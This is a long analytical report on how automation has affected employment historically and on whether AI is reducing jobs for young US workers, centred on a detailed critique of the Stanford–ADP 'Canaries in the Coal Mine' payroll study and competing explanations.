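Robots have probably reduced the labor needed for each order at Amazon, given how much walking they eliminate and how fast some people now pick. Whether they will reduce the total number of warehouse jobs depends on how much more people will buy online and how soon machines can pick reliably, neither of which anyone can observe yet. In 2025, order fillers and stock clerks (458,000) and people who move goods by hand (433,000) together made up almost half of the industry's workers. Amazon stopped using Blue Jay within months of announcing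 it, which suggests that replacing these workers may take longer than the company's planners hoped.

The forecast for 2027 is still large enough to matter nationally. If all 160,000 avoided hires would have been in warehouses, they would outnumber the roughly 103,000 jobs the whole industry has lost since its peak.

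## How long the effects took in the four occupations, and why

The number of tellers, typesetters and telephone operators peaked roughly 40 to 60 years after the first machine that could do their main task appeared. Warehouse robots are too new for the same comparison.

| | Bank tellers | Typesetters | Telephone operators | Warehouse workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Cash machine | Linotype | Automatic switch | Mobile robot |
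| First machine | 1969 (first in the US) | 1886 (first use) | 1889 (invention) | by 2012 |
| Wide adoption | 1990–1995 | about 1895 | 1930s | since 2012, unfinished |
| Early finding on jobs | 1997: technology shrank bank employment | 1895: 15 offices lost 36% of their printers | 1932: dial service removed two-thirds of operators' job opportunities | 2019: no extensive unemployment expected within a decade |
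| Peak employment | about 2007 | 1930, then level to 1960 | late 1940s | 2022 |
| Clear decline | 2010s | 1960s | 1960s | none yet |
| First machine to wide adoption | 21–26 years | 9 years | 41–51 years | – |
| First machine to peak | 38 years | 44 years | about 60 years | at least 10 years |
| Early finding to peak | 10 years | 35 years | about 15 years | 3 years |
| Peak to clear decline | 3–12 years | 30–40 years | about 10–20 years | – |

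Several of these dates are approximate, and sources disagree about operator employment. Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, says the number of operators peaked at about 180,000 in the 1930s and declined in the 1960s and 1970s. His peak matches the 1930 census count for telephone companies, but the complete census records behind that count end in 1940, so they could not show a later peak. Semafor reports 340,000 operators in the 1950s.

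### What the cases share and where they differ

All four early findings came before employment peaked. The 1895 and 1932 findings covered places where the machines were already in use, and were broadly right about them. The long delays appear in the national totals. A city that switched to dial service lost at least half of its young operators almost at once, and urban bank branches were cutting tellers while the national number was still growing.

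Demand grew in all four cases, but for different reasons. The Linotype made printing cheaper, so customers ordered more. Banks opened branches partly because new laws allowed them to. More households and businesses got telephones, and shoppers moved online.

The declines also had different causes. Tellers and typesetters kept their jobs through one wave of machines and lost many of them during a second, when phones let customers bank at home and computers turned reporters' own typing into type. Operators faced a single technology that spread slowly from one exchange to the next.

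An observer in 1930 could therefore have forecast much of the decline in operators' jobs from the number of exchanges AT&T had yet to convert, but not when growth in calls would stop offsetting it. The Linotype, by contrast, gave no basis for forecasting the decline in typesetters' jobs.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Electric motors are the standard example of slow adoption, largely because of the economic historian Paul David. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) defends the comparison between computers and electric motors that he had first made a decade earlier, when economists were asking why computers had raised productivity so little.

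Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories changed from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines below. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use. When factories first bought electric motors, they used them to turn the same shafts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Factories gained more when each machine had its own motor, because they could then do without the shafts and arrange the machines to suit the work.

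Electric motors supplied less than half a percent of the power for American factory machinery at the end of the 1880s and about 5 percent in 1899. By 1929, about 45 years after a factory first used one, they supplied 78 percent. Output per hour of work grew 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterward. David found that the faster growth of the 1920s was strongly associated with the use of a separate motor for each machine.

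Figures that Devine takes from the economist John Kendrick show that factory output rose 122 percent and hours worked rose 74 percent between 1899 and 1919. Over the next ten years, output rose another 64 percent, but hours fell 5 percent. Assembly lines and the end of wartime production also affected the second period, so motors can't explain the whole difference. But anyone who judged electrification by its first two decades of growth would have associated it with a large increase in factory work.

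The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were a poor match for electricity because their prices fell much faster. David replied with estimates that the price of computer services, including software, fell 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, while the price of electric power fell 7.0 percent a year between 1899 and 1948. The reply is only partly convincing, because David's own figure for electricity in a comparably early decade, 1892 to 1902, is 1.3 percent a year. His better answer was that the pace depended on how hard it was to change everything else in the factory, and cheaper power did little to speed up those changes. He also warned against using electricity's history to predict the dates of later changes.

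### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing a business costs money before it brings benefits. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics mismeasure productivity during this period. Suppose 100 workers make 100 machines a month, and their employer moves ten of them to redesigning the production line. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, because the statistics include the ten workers' wages but not the new design. Once the redesign is finished, all 100 workers might make 120 machines. Productivity then appears to jump, partly because the design is capital that nobody counted. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

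Because official accounts leave out most of this hidden capital, the researchers estimated it from share prices. If a firm's market value rises by more than its visible investment, they treat the difference as the value of new designs, training and procedures. After adjusting for the hidden capital linked to software and computer hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017.

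The method's main weakness is that it relies on share prices. Investors may value a company highly because it has little competition or because they are too optimistic, and the method could count the extra value as hidden capital in either case. The researchers also acknowledge a simpler explanation for slow productivity growth, that the new technology is less useful than its supporters believe.

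Some of the early losses in productivity are real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses US Census Bureau surveys of factories for 2017 and 2021, before most firms had generative AI. Factories that used more AI were at first less productive than similar factories that used less. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. At older factories, about half of the loss in productivity came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

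Over the four years, greater use of AI was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell 1.5 percent. The result covers only businesses that survived, and the surveys don't give the exact year each factory adopted AI. Still, the order of events resembles that in the New York printing offices, which cut jobs when they installed Linotypes and probably regained them within a few years. Employment could instead rise first and fall later if a firm needs more labor per unit of output while it reorganizes. The J-curve therefore implies that early data will mislead, but not whether they will make the effect on jobs look too good or too bad.

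### Job losses in recessions

Even after a machine is working well, an employer may wait for a recession before cutting jobs. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that essentially all American job losses in routine occupations since the 1980s happened during downturns. Routine occupations are those in which people follow set procedures, such as clerical work and machine operation. After the recessions that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, these jobs did not return as output recovered, which is why total employment recovered slowly.

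One likely reason is that reorganizing is cheaper when business is slow. During a boom, a firm that stops to retrain its staff and rearrange their work gives up sales. In a recession it has fewer sales to lose, and it may have to lay people off anyway. When orders return, it can expand with machines instead of rehiring.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017). They found that employment had not recovered more slowly after recent recessions, even in industries with many routine tasks. If technology were the main cause of the slow American recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, since they were also losing routine jobs. The results don't contradict the timing that Jaimovich and Siu found in the United States, but they suggest that something particular to American employers or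 policy contributed to it.

Slumps also complicate the histories of the four occupations. The Linotype spread during the depression of the 1890s, the number of young telephone operators fell sharply in the 1930s, and the number of bank branches began to fall after the financial crisis of 2008. Many printing jobs returned when the economy recovered, but the young operators' jobs and the bank branches did not. Nobody could have told these cases apart using only job counts taken during a slump. A technology that firms adopt during a long boom may also appear harmless to employment until the next recession.

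### Waiting for a new generation of workers

Employment also adjusts slowly when experienced workers can't do the new jobs. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared two periods in the United States: the decades after 1900, when electricity and assembly lines transformed manufacturing, and the decades after 1980, when computers and communications technology spread. They scored each occupation by how many of its workers were in industries that used the new technology heavily. They then estimated

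change in log employment = β × exposure + a constant,

over longer and longer periods from the starting year. A positive β means that employment grew faster in the more exposed occupations. They did the same for wages.

Employment in the exposed occupations rose strongly between 1900 and 1920, and older and younger workers moved into them to a similar extent. After 1980, relative wages in the exposed occupations rose quickly, but relative employment did not start to rise until after 2000, and younger workers accounted for all of that growth.

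Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skills. Older workers in other occupations already did tasks fairly similar to manufacturing in 1900, but in 1980 their work was much less similar to that of the managers, scientists and instructors who benefited from computers. When few experienced workers can move, employers bid up the pay of those who already have the skills. Higher pay attracts young people who are still choosing what to learn, so employment grows only as fast as one generation replaces another.

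The key parameter in Adão and colleagues' model is the short-run elasticity of labor supply, which measures how readily workers change occupations when relative pay changes. The model reproduces the computer era well when this elasticity is zero, meaning that no experienced workers move. Raising it to 3 cuts the welfare loss from slow adjustment by a third. The gradual spread of the technology could also have delayed employment growth, but they point out that it can't explain why wages rose so far ahead of employment.

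The comparison covers only two episodes, and in the earlier one the First World War also raised demand for factory workers. The data cover only men, while most telephone operators were women. The research also follows occupations that gained from a technology, so it is better evidence of where workers went than of how quickly they lost their old jobs. But its findings fit the histories of printing, where hand compositors already had most of the skills the Linotype required, and of telephones, where older operators had few skills that other employers needed.

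### The cases that people choose to retell

The four histories may exaggerate how long automation usually takes to reduce employment. Writers retell the story of bank tellers, for example, because it is surprising. Brookings introduced it in 2019 with the words "a funny thing happened" and concluded that tellers would probably keep working alongside cash machines. It counted 472,000 tellers in 2018, and the number has since fallen sharply.

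The same article mentions two occupations that fared much worse. The United States had almost 270,000 travel agents in 1990, and more than four in five of those jobs had disappeared by the time the article appeared, as customers booked trips online. There were more than 67,000 elevator operators in 1930, and the census no longer lists the occupation. Neither occupation is known to have grown alongside the technology that replaced it, but the article's figures don't rule out a short period of growth after the technology arrived. The figures for travel agents begin several years before online booking, and the article gives a figure for elevator operators in only one year.

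These occupations had less protection than the four in the table. Automatic elevators did nearly all of the operator's job, and cheaper rides would not have led people to take many more. Travel websites let customers do the work themselves, so travel agency employees could lose work without their agencies reorganizing first. Mobile banking similarly let bank customers do the work themselves.

Bessen considered only one occupation in the 1950 census, elevator operator, to have been eliminated by automation. That finding depends on what counts as automation. Telegraph operators also disappeared from the census, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated*, but Bessen attributed their disappearance to technological obsolescence, because people stopped sending telegrams.

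Studying all occupations avoids the problem of choosing memorable ones. Schmidt and colleagues did this using patents, and found that employment generally fell in occupations whose tasks resembled what new technology could do. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured the total change in the mix of American jobs since 1880. For each decade, they added up the changes in every occupational group's share of employment, counting rises and falls alike as positive amounts. Sales jobs, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 percentage points to that decade's total.

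By this measure, the most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970, and the calmest was 1990 to 2017, when computers were spreading through offices. Large changes usually took decades. Farming's share of employment, for example, fell from more than 40 percent in 1880 to around 3 percent in 1970, or about four points a decade. But the measure uses only 20 broad groups, so a small occupation such as travel agent could collapse without affecting it much.

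Retail sales work declined faster. According to Deming and colleagues, its share of American jobs held steady at about 7.5 percent from 2003 to 2013, then fell to 5.7 percent by 2023. Shops lost 850,000 sales jobs in those ten years, while the economy gained more than 19 million jobs overall. The researchers think online retailers' use of AI to recommend products and manage stock contributed to the decline, but they can't separate its effect from that of online shopping in general.

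### Whether AI will be faster

AI avoids some of the delays that earlier machines faced. Manufacturers had to build every Linotype, and AT&T had to re-equip whole exchanges, but most office workers already have the equipment they need to use AI. A software company can send an improved version to all its customers on the same day, and new versions appear within months. AI can also help offices reorganize, since much of that work consists of writing and connecting programs.

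The economist Anton Korinek told The Atlantic that he was "super worried" about major job losses in the United States as soon as 2026, in a remark that Semafor quoted in March of that year. He based this partly on conversations with people at AI companies, who seemed to him to be frightened by their own technology, not just promoting it.

Semafor's columnist took the opposite view, predicting that most people now of working age would keep their jobs and that their children would be the ones affected. The prediction was based on the sixty years or more that automatic switching took to replace operators. That comparison probably exaggerates employers' reluctance to change. When AT&T first tested automatic switches, they were not yet as good as operators, although the column describes the early switches as more than capable of the job. Some of the sixty years therefore went into improving the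 technology, and AI may get through that stage much faster.

Rinehart gives a better reason to expect delay, which is that a firm's activities depend on one another. An insurer might install a program that assesses claims in seconds, but still have to change its approval rules, records and complaint handling before it needs fewer staff. Rinehart reports that in some surveys 80 percent or more of such projects fail. He also cites research on the tractor, which was invented in the 1890s but spread through the Wheat Belt in the 1920s and the Corn Belt in the 1930s, after both the machines and the farms had changed.

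*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8 percent of American factories used any AI in 2021, and far fewer used it intensively. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran told MIT Sloan. The survey predates ChatGPT and covers factories, where AI has to work with physical machinery, so offices may well adopt it faster.

Personal computers are a closer precedent for office work, and they also suggest that the effects take time. They became common within about a decade and ran software that firms could buy ready-made. But David describes many firms still using them in 1990 to imitate the simple terminals of their old central computers, much as factories had first used electric motors to turn their old shafts. Workers produced more documents, and better-looking ones, but the way their work was organized changed little.

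AI will probably shorten the time between a useful invention and its wide use. The evidence that it will shorten the time firms take to reorganize is weaker, especially for older firms. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms lost less productivity after adopting AI, so some of the fastest changes may come from new competitors that take customers from established firms. Employees of the established firms could then lose their jobs before their employers reorganize, as happened to travel agents.

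Faster adoption could also make the same number of job losses more harmful. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which displaced workers wait for a limited number of retraining places. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs and colleges can retrain 100 a year. If the losses are spread over ten years, everyone can get a place. If they occur within two years, 800 people are still waiting at the end of the second year, and some of them give up looking for work permanently. The result depends on retraining being slow to expand, and many displaced workers find jobs without retraining. But the telephone companies' conversions were also sudden, and they did lasting harm to older operators.

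## Young workers in American payroll records

American payroll records show that employment has grown overall since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but has fallen in one group of young workers. The pattern was similar in the early years of dial telephones. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in other occupations.

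The three Stanford University economists first published the study in August 2025 and have revised it since. They call their results early indicators and don't claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

### The payroll sample

ADP runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. The study uses firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers under 70 at any one time.

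Following the same firms keeps a new ADP client's existing workers from being counted as new hires. But it leaves out firms that opened or closed, and surviving firms tend to grow faster than others. Employment in the sample rose 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1 percent growth in all American payroll jobs. The sample also includes few firms with fewer than ten employees, and a larger share of its workers are in exposed occupations than is true nationally.

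Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI language models. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and bank tellers. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers and people who move goods by hand.

ADP had no job title for about 30 percent of workers, so the researchers filled the gaps where they could from the same person's earlier or later records. They report that this made little difference to the pattern, but employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent with the gaps filled and by 8 percent without.

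### Calculating the shortfall

For all ages together, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6 percent in the whole sample. The differences among young workers were much larger. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing one result by the other gives

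0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

or a shortfall of 19 percent.

The calculation assumes that without AI, the number of young workers in exposed occupations, such as accounting and customer service, would have grown as fast as the number in less exposed ones, such as cleaning and nursing. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than from a fall in exposed jobs.

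Young people who change their plans can also widen the gap without losing work. In November 2022 the two most exposed fifths had about 57 percent of the sample's young workers, or 570 of every 1,000, and the other occupations had 430. By June 2026 the numbers were about 507 and 473. Suppose that 20 of the 473 would have taken exposed jobs if employers had offered them. Had they done so, the numbers would have been 527 and 453, and the shortfall would have been 12 percent instead of 19. Those 20 people add 7 points to the measured gap although all of them have jobs. They resemble the young women in cities with dial telephones who became typists instead of operators.

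A second comparison is with workers aged 35 to 49, whose employment grew by about 10 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. If companies had needed less software or bookkeeping, employment of these workers should have fallen too. The comparison does much less to rule out explanations that mainly affect beginners, such as a general reluctance to hire.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

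The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm after being absent the month before, and a departure when a worker disappeared from one. They calculated each rate by dividing the twelve-month total by the number employed a year earlier. Since 2022, departure rates among young workers have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hiring rates have fallen too, and a difference in hiring between more and less exposed young workers emerged after 2022.

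A hiring slowdown affects the number of young workers especially quickly. Nearly everyone who was between 22 and 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so counts of that age group on the two dates cover almost entirely different people. A count of workers of all ages changes more slowly because it includes more long-serving employees.

Hiring has slowed across the whole economy, which creates a problem for the AI explanation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* identifies a low hiring rate as a major cause of the weak job market for young graduates. Slow hiring affects a 23-year-old looking for a first job more than a 45-year-old accountant who already has one. Occupations exposed to AI also require degrees more often, so people enter them later. Many plumbers have started work by 20, when most future accountants are still in college. A general hiring slowdown could therefore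 reduce the number of accountants aged 22 to 25 more than the number of plumbers that age, even if AI had no effect.

The researchers reply that the same gap appears in occupations that few graduates enter, and among workers aged 18 to 21. People start the more and less exposed of these jobs at similar ages, so a general hiring freeze should affect both more equally. This is a good answer, although the 18-to-21 group is small and its numbers fluctuate.

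Some evidence points to layoffs as well as hiring. A California study that the researchers cite found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations.

### Automating and complementary uses of AI

If AI is responsible, employment should have fallen most where people use it to replace work. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude and classifies people's conversations with it. A user who tells Claude to format a document is automating a task, while one who asks it to explain a subject or check a database query is using it to complement their own work.

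The researchers compared employment growth with three measures at once: the share of an occupation's conversations that automate tasks, the share that complement the worker, and overall use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation (a measure of the spread between occupations) in the automating share. The difference was 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero above 40. The complementary share had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

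The researchers consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be reducing employment, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern. But the classification is rough. In the March 2025 data, general maintenance and repair workers rank among the occupations with the most complementary use, probably because the ranking is based on a small number of conversations. Supervisors of office staff were among the most automated occupations in that release but among the most complementary in later ones. The result for young workers still held after the change of data, though the estimate fell from 10 points to 8.

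Young workers' employment also fell most steeply in the states where people used Claude most. In those states, employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 percent. By region, it fell 21 percent in the West and 7 percent in the South. Either heavy use of AI or a slump in technology hiring could produce that pattern, since the West Coast has many technology companies.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between AI exposure and the inflation-adjusted starting pay of young hires. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting salaries might be expected to fall if employers wanted fewer young accountants and just as many people were looking for the work, but employers may be reluctant to cut advertised salaries. The records also cover only base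 pay, so cuts to bonuses or share awards would not appear in them.

### How 13 percent became 19 percent

The study's headline figure has risen with each major version, but part of the rise comes from a change in what it measures.

| Version | Data through | Headline shortfall | Measure used | Shortfall on the 2026 measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | within firms | 15% |
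| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | within firms | – |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | simple comparison | 19% |

The first two figures came from comparisons within the same firm. Suppose a bank stops hiring, and the numbers of young analysts and young cleaners it employs both fall by 10 percent. A within-firm comparison shows no gap between the two groups. But if the bank employs far more analysts than cleaners, a simple count across all firms shows a loss mainly in jobs exposed to AI, such as the analysts' jobs. The November version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), therefore described its 16 percent figure as a decline after controlling for shocks to firms.

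The 2026 headline figure has no such control. The researchers say they prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modeling choices. By that measure, the shortfall grew from 15 to 19 percent in eleven months, a rise of 4 percentage points rather than 6.

The within-firm result has become weaker. Between versions, the researchers improved how they match ADP's job titles to exposure scores and began filling in missing titles. When they applied the August 2025 rules for choosing firms to the new data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth was about 5 percent and no longer statistically significant. The same method gave about 11 percent in the original release, slightly below that release's headline figure. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth remained similar, at about 12 percent compared with 10 percent originally.

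With looser rules that admit smaller firms, both declines are significant, at about 7 percent for the most exposed fifth and 11 percent for the next. The researchers acknowledge in a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that these estimates have become more sensitive to such choices. The largest decline within firms is also not in the most exposed occupations, which counts somewhat against the AI explanation.

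### Trends that began before ChatGPT

The gap was already changing before November 2022. The researchers tracked it in a smaller set of firms with records back to January 2018. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment held up better in exposed occupations, many of which people could do from home. The most exposed fifth gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It had lost that gain by November 2022 and roughly another 17 points by June 2026.

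These figures imply that the relative decline was no faster after ChatGPT than before it. The most exposed fifth fell behind by about 5.4 points a year between mid-2020 and November 2022, and by about 4.7 points a year after that. Such a steep earlier decline makes it hard to attribute the later one to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, a 2026 paper by Frank and colleagues, also documented a decline that began before ChatGPT's release.

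Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that if exposed occupations had only been losing their pandemic gains, the decline should have stopped once those gains were gone, but it went on for more than three years. This makes a simple reversal of the pandemic gains unlikely if 2018 and 2019 were normal years, which is hard to check with records that begin in 2018. The length of the decline also doesn't show what kept it going.

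### Interest rates and timing

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, in the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), point to interest rates and pre-ChatGPT differences between occupations as competing explanations. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding, and firms that aren't expanding have less need for beginners.

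The Stanford researchers replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that the most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Higher rates should therefore have hurt the comparison group more. But the estimates come from the years before 2020, mostly reflect industries that produce goods, and do not separate young workers from older ones, so they could easily miss the effect of higher rates on young staff at software companies.

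In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also conceded that the decline in exposed occupations before 2024 was probably due, at least in part, to something other than AI. When they controlled for each firm's overall hiring, the decline became significant only in 2024. A start in 2024 is more believable anyway, since few employers could have reorganized their work within months of ChatGPT's release. But the 19 percent shortfall is measured from November 2022, so it includes more than a year of decline that the researchers do not attribute to AI alone.

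### Education, remote work and technology firms

To test other explanations, the researchers calculated employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in each of about 600 occupations and compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth. They then adjusted for other characteristics of the occupations. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

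| Adjusted for | Firms present since 2018 | 95 percent interval | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 | −19.3 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant, but the confidence interval still includes the unadjusted gap of 17.9 points. Education and exposure are too closely related across occupations for the data to separate their effects precisely.

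How to interpret the smaller figure depends on why education matters. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so AI may be hurting graduates because of what they studied. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But if schools and colleges taught less during the pandemic, or employers had hired too many graduates beforehand, the adjustment removes an effect unrelated to AI.

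Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at occupations with few graduates and occupations with many, and found different patterns. Where at most 30 percent of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. Problems with college education can't easily explain that. Where at least 70 percent have degrees, young workers' employment fell in general, with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. This second comparison leaves out the least exposed fifth of occupations, because none of them has more than 35 percent graduates. Still, it gives little support to the idea that AI exposure determined which graduate jobs declined.

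Remote work may also discourage employers from hiring beginners, who learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues. Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. When the Stanford researchers applied nearly the same method to ADP's records, remote work no longer mattered much and the link with AI became stronger. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and measured seniority by role, while the Stanford researchers used age. Neither group has shown which data give the right answer. The payroll gap also appears in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

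A slump in the technology industry explains even less of the gap. Leaving out computer occupations narrows it from 19.3 to 19.0 points, and leaving out technology firms narrows it to 16.6. About one in ten young American graduates works in high-tech industries, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

### A weaker pattern in national surveys

Between 2022 and 2024, ADP's payroll records show young workers' employment growing 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, the gap was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, to match the payroll sample, barely changed the result.

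Much of the disagreement is about the less exposed jobs. Among full-time employees in the survey, young workers' employment was flat in the least exposed fifth of jobs and fell by about 2 percent in the most exposed fifth. In the payroll sample, employment in the least exposed fifth grew by 11 to 17 percent in each of five broad sectors. That growth may be limited to large, surviving firms. If so, it is a poor guide to how exposed jobs across the country would have grown without AI. If the less exposed jobs had not grown, an 11 percent fall in exposed jobs would be a shortfall of 11 percent, not 19.

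The two sources give similar results in professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the payroll gap was 7 points but, in the survey, exposed jobs grew 25 points faster than the least exposed. Some of the difference arises because the Census Bureau changed how it weights survey responses in 2024. Counting respondents without weights raises the overall survey gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the size of their gap appears specific to the ADP sample and warn against applying it to the whole economy.

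The monthly government survey that produces the unemployment rate is too small to track young workers reliably by occupation. In a typical month it reaches between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the survey to study recent graduates as a group. They found no significant rise in their unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Graduate employment in jobs exposed to AI could still have fallen if graduates found other work, since someone who wanted to be an analyst but became a shop manager is not unemployed.

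### Government hiring records

Official records that link workers to their employers provide stronger support. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) grouped workers by state and industry and compared the groups most exposed to AI with the rest. After statistical adjustment, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. As in the ADP records, the main cause was a drop in hiring.

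These records don't depend on who buys ADP's services, so the payroll pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. But they measure exposure to AI less precisely because they group workers by industry. A hospital's receptionists and nurses are counted together, though AI can do much more of a receptionist's work.

Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025, but found no evidence that they explain the rapid drop in hiring. That drop is puzzling because it came immediately after ChatGPT appeared, before most firms had any way to use it in their work. Some employers may have hired less in anticipation of AI, but another shock to the same industries at about the same time would also produce an immediate fall. The immediate fall fits poorly with the Stanford researchers' finding that the decline within firms became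 significant only in 2024.

### Readings since June 2026

Stanford and ADP now publish monthly updates. Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune in June 2026, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." Each update includes only firms with five years of continuous records, so the set of firms changes slightly each month and small monthly movements mean little.

In July, employment at all ages was 0.1 percent higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1 percent higher in the least exposed, according to Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, in *Canaries Dashboard*. In June, it had been down 0.2 percent from a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and up 0.6 percent in the least exposed. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell 1.3 percent over the year to July.

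Separate figures for men and women suggest that the gap among young workers may now be widening more slowly. Since ChatGPT's release, young women's employment has fallen by 4.5 percent a year in the most exposed fifth and grown by 1.3 percent a year in the least exposed, a difference of 5.8 points, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*. Over the most recent year it reports, their employment fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed fifth and 3.6 percent in the least exposed, a difference of 1.8 points. For young men, the difference narrowed from 5.2 to 4.2 points. The least exposed fifth contains only about 6 percent of the sample's workers, so a single year's figure for it may not be reliable.

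The update of October 21, 2026 reports that young workers' employment losses in exposed occupations have deepened, with weaker signs of the same pattern up to age 34. The signs among older workers may have appeared because AI has begun to affect more experienced workers, or because people whom employers didn't hire at 23 are now missing from the count at 27. Hiring and departure rates for workers in their late twenties would help distinguish these explanations, because only the first requires employers to treat experienced workers differently from before.

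## What national employment statistics can detect

National statistics cover all kinds of employers, so they avoid the main weakness of ADP's records, which include only one payroll company's clients. But national statistics are bad at showing changes in small groups. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has used them since 2025 to check whether AI is changing the mix of American jobs, and has found no clear effect. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and a nonprofit called RAISE US also used national figures, but concluded that 1.5 million white-collar jobs were missing.

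### The Budget Lab's index

The Lab's main measure is a dissimilarity index, which is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs at an earlier date. If s is an occupation's share of employment, the index is

D = ½ × the sum over all occupations of |s now − s then|.

For example, suppose a town has 100 workers in three occupations.

| Occupation | Then | Now | Change |
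|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Nurses | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Drivers | 20 | 23 | +3 |

The changes add up to 12 if rises and falls are both counted as positive. The formula halves this because each move between occupations counts twice, as a loss in one and a gain in another. The index is therefore 6 percent, and six people would have to go back to clerical work to restore the old mix.

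The index doesn't show what caused a change. It would be 6 percent whether software had replaced the clerks or an aging population had needed more nurses. It also depends only on each occupation's share of employment, so if every occupation in the town lost a tenth of its workers, the index would be zero.

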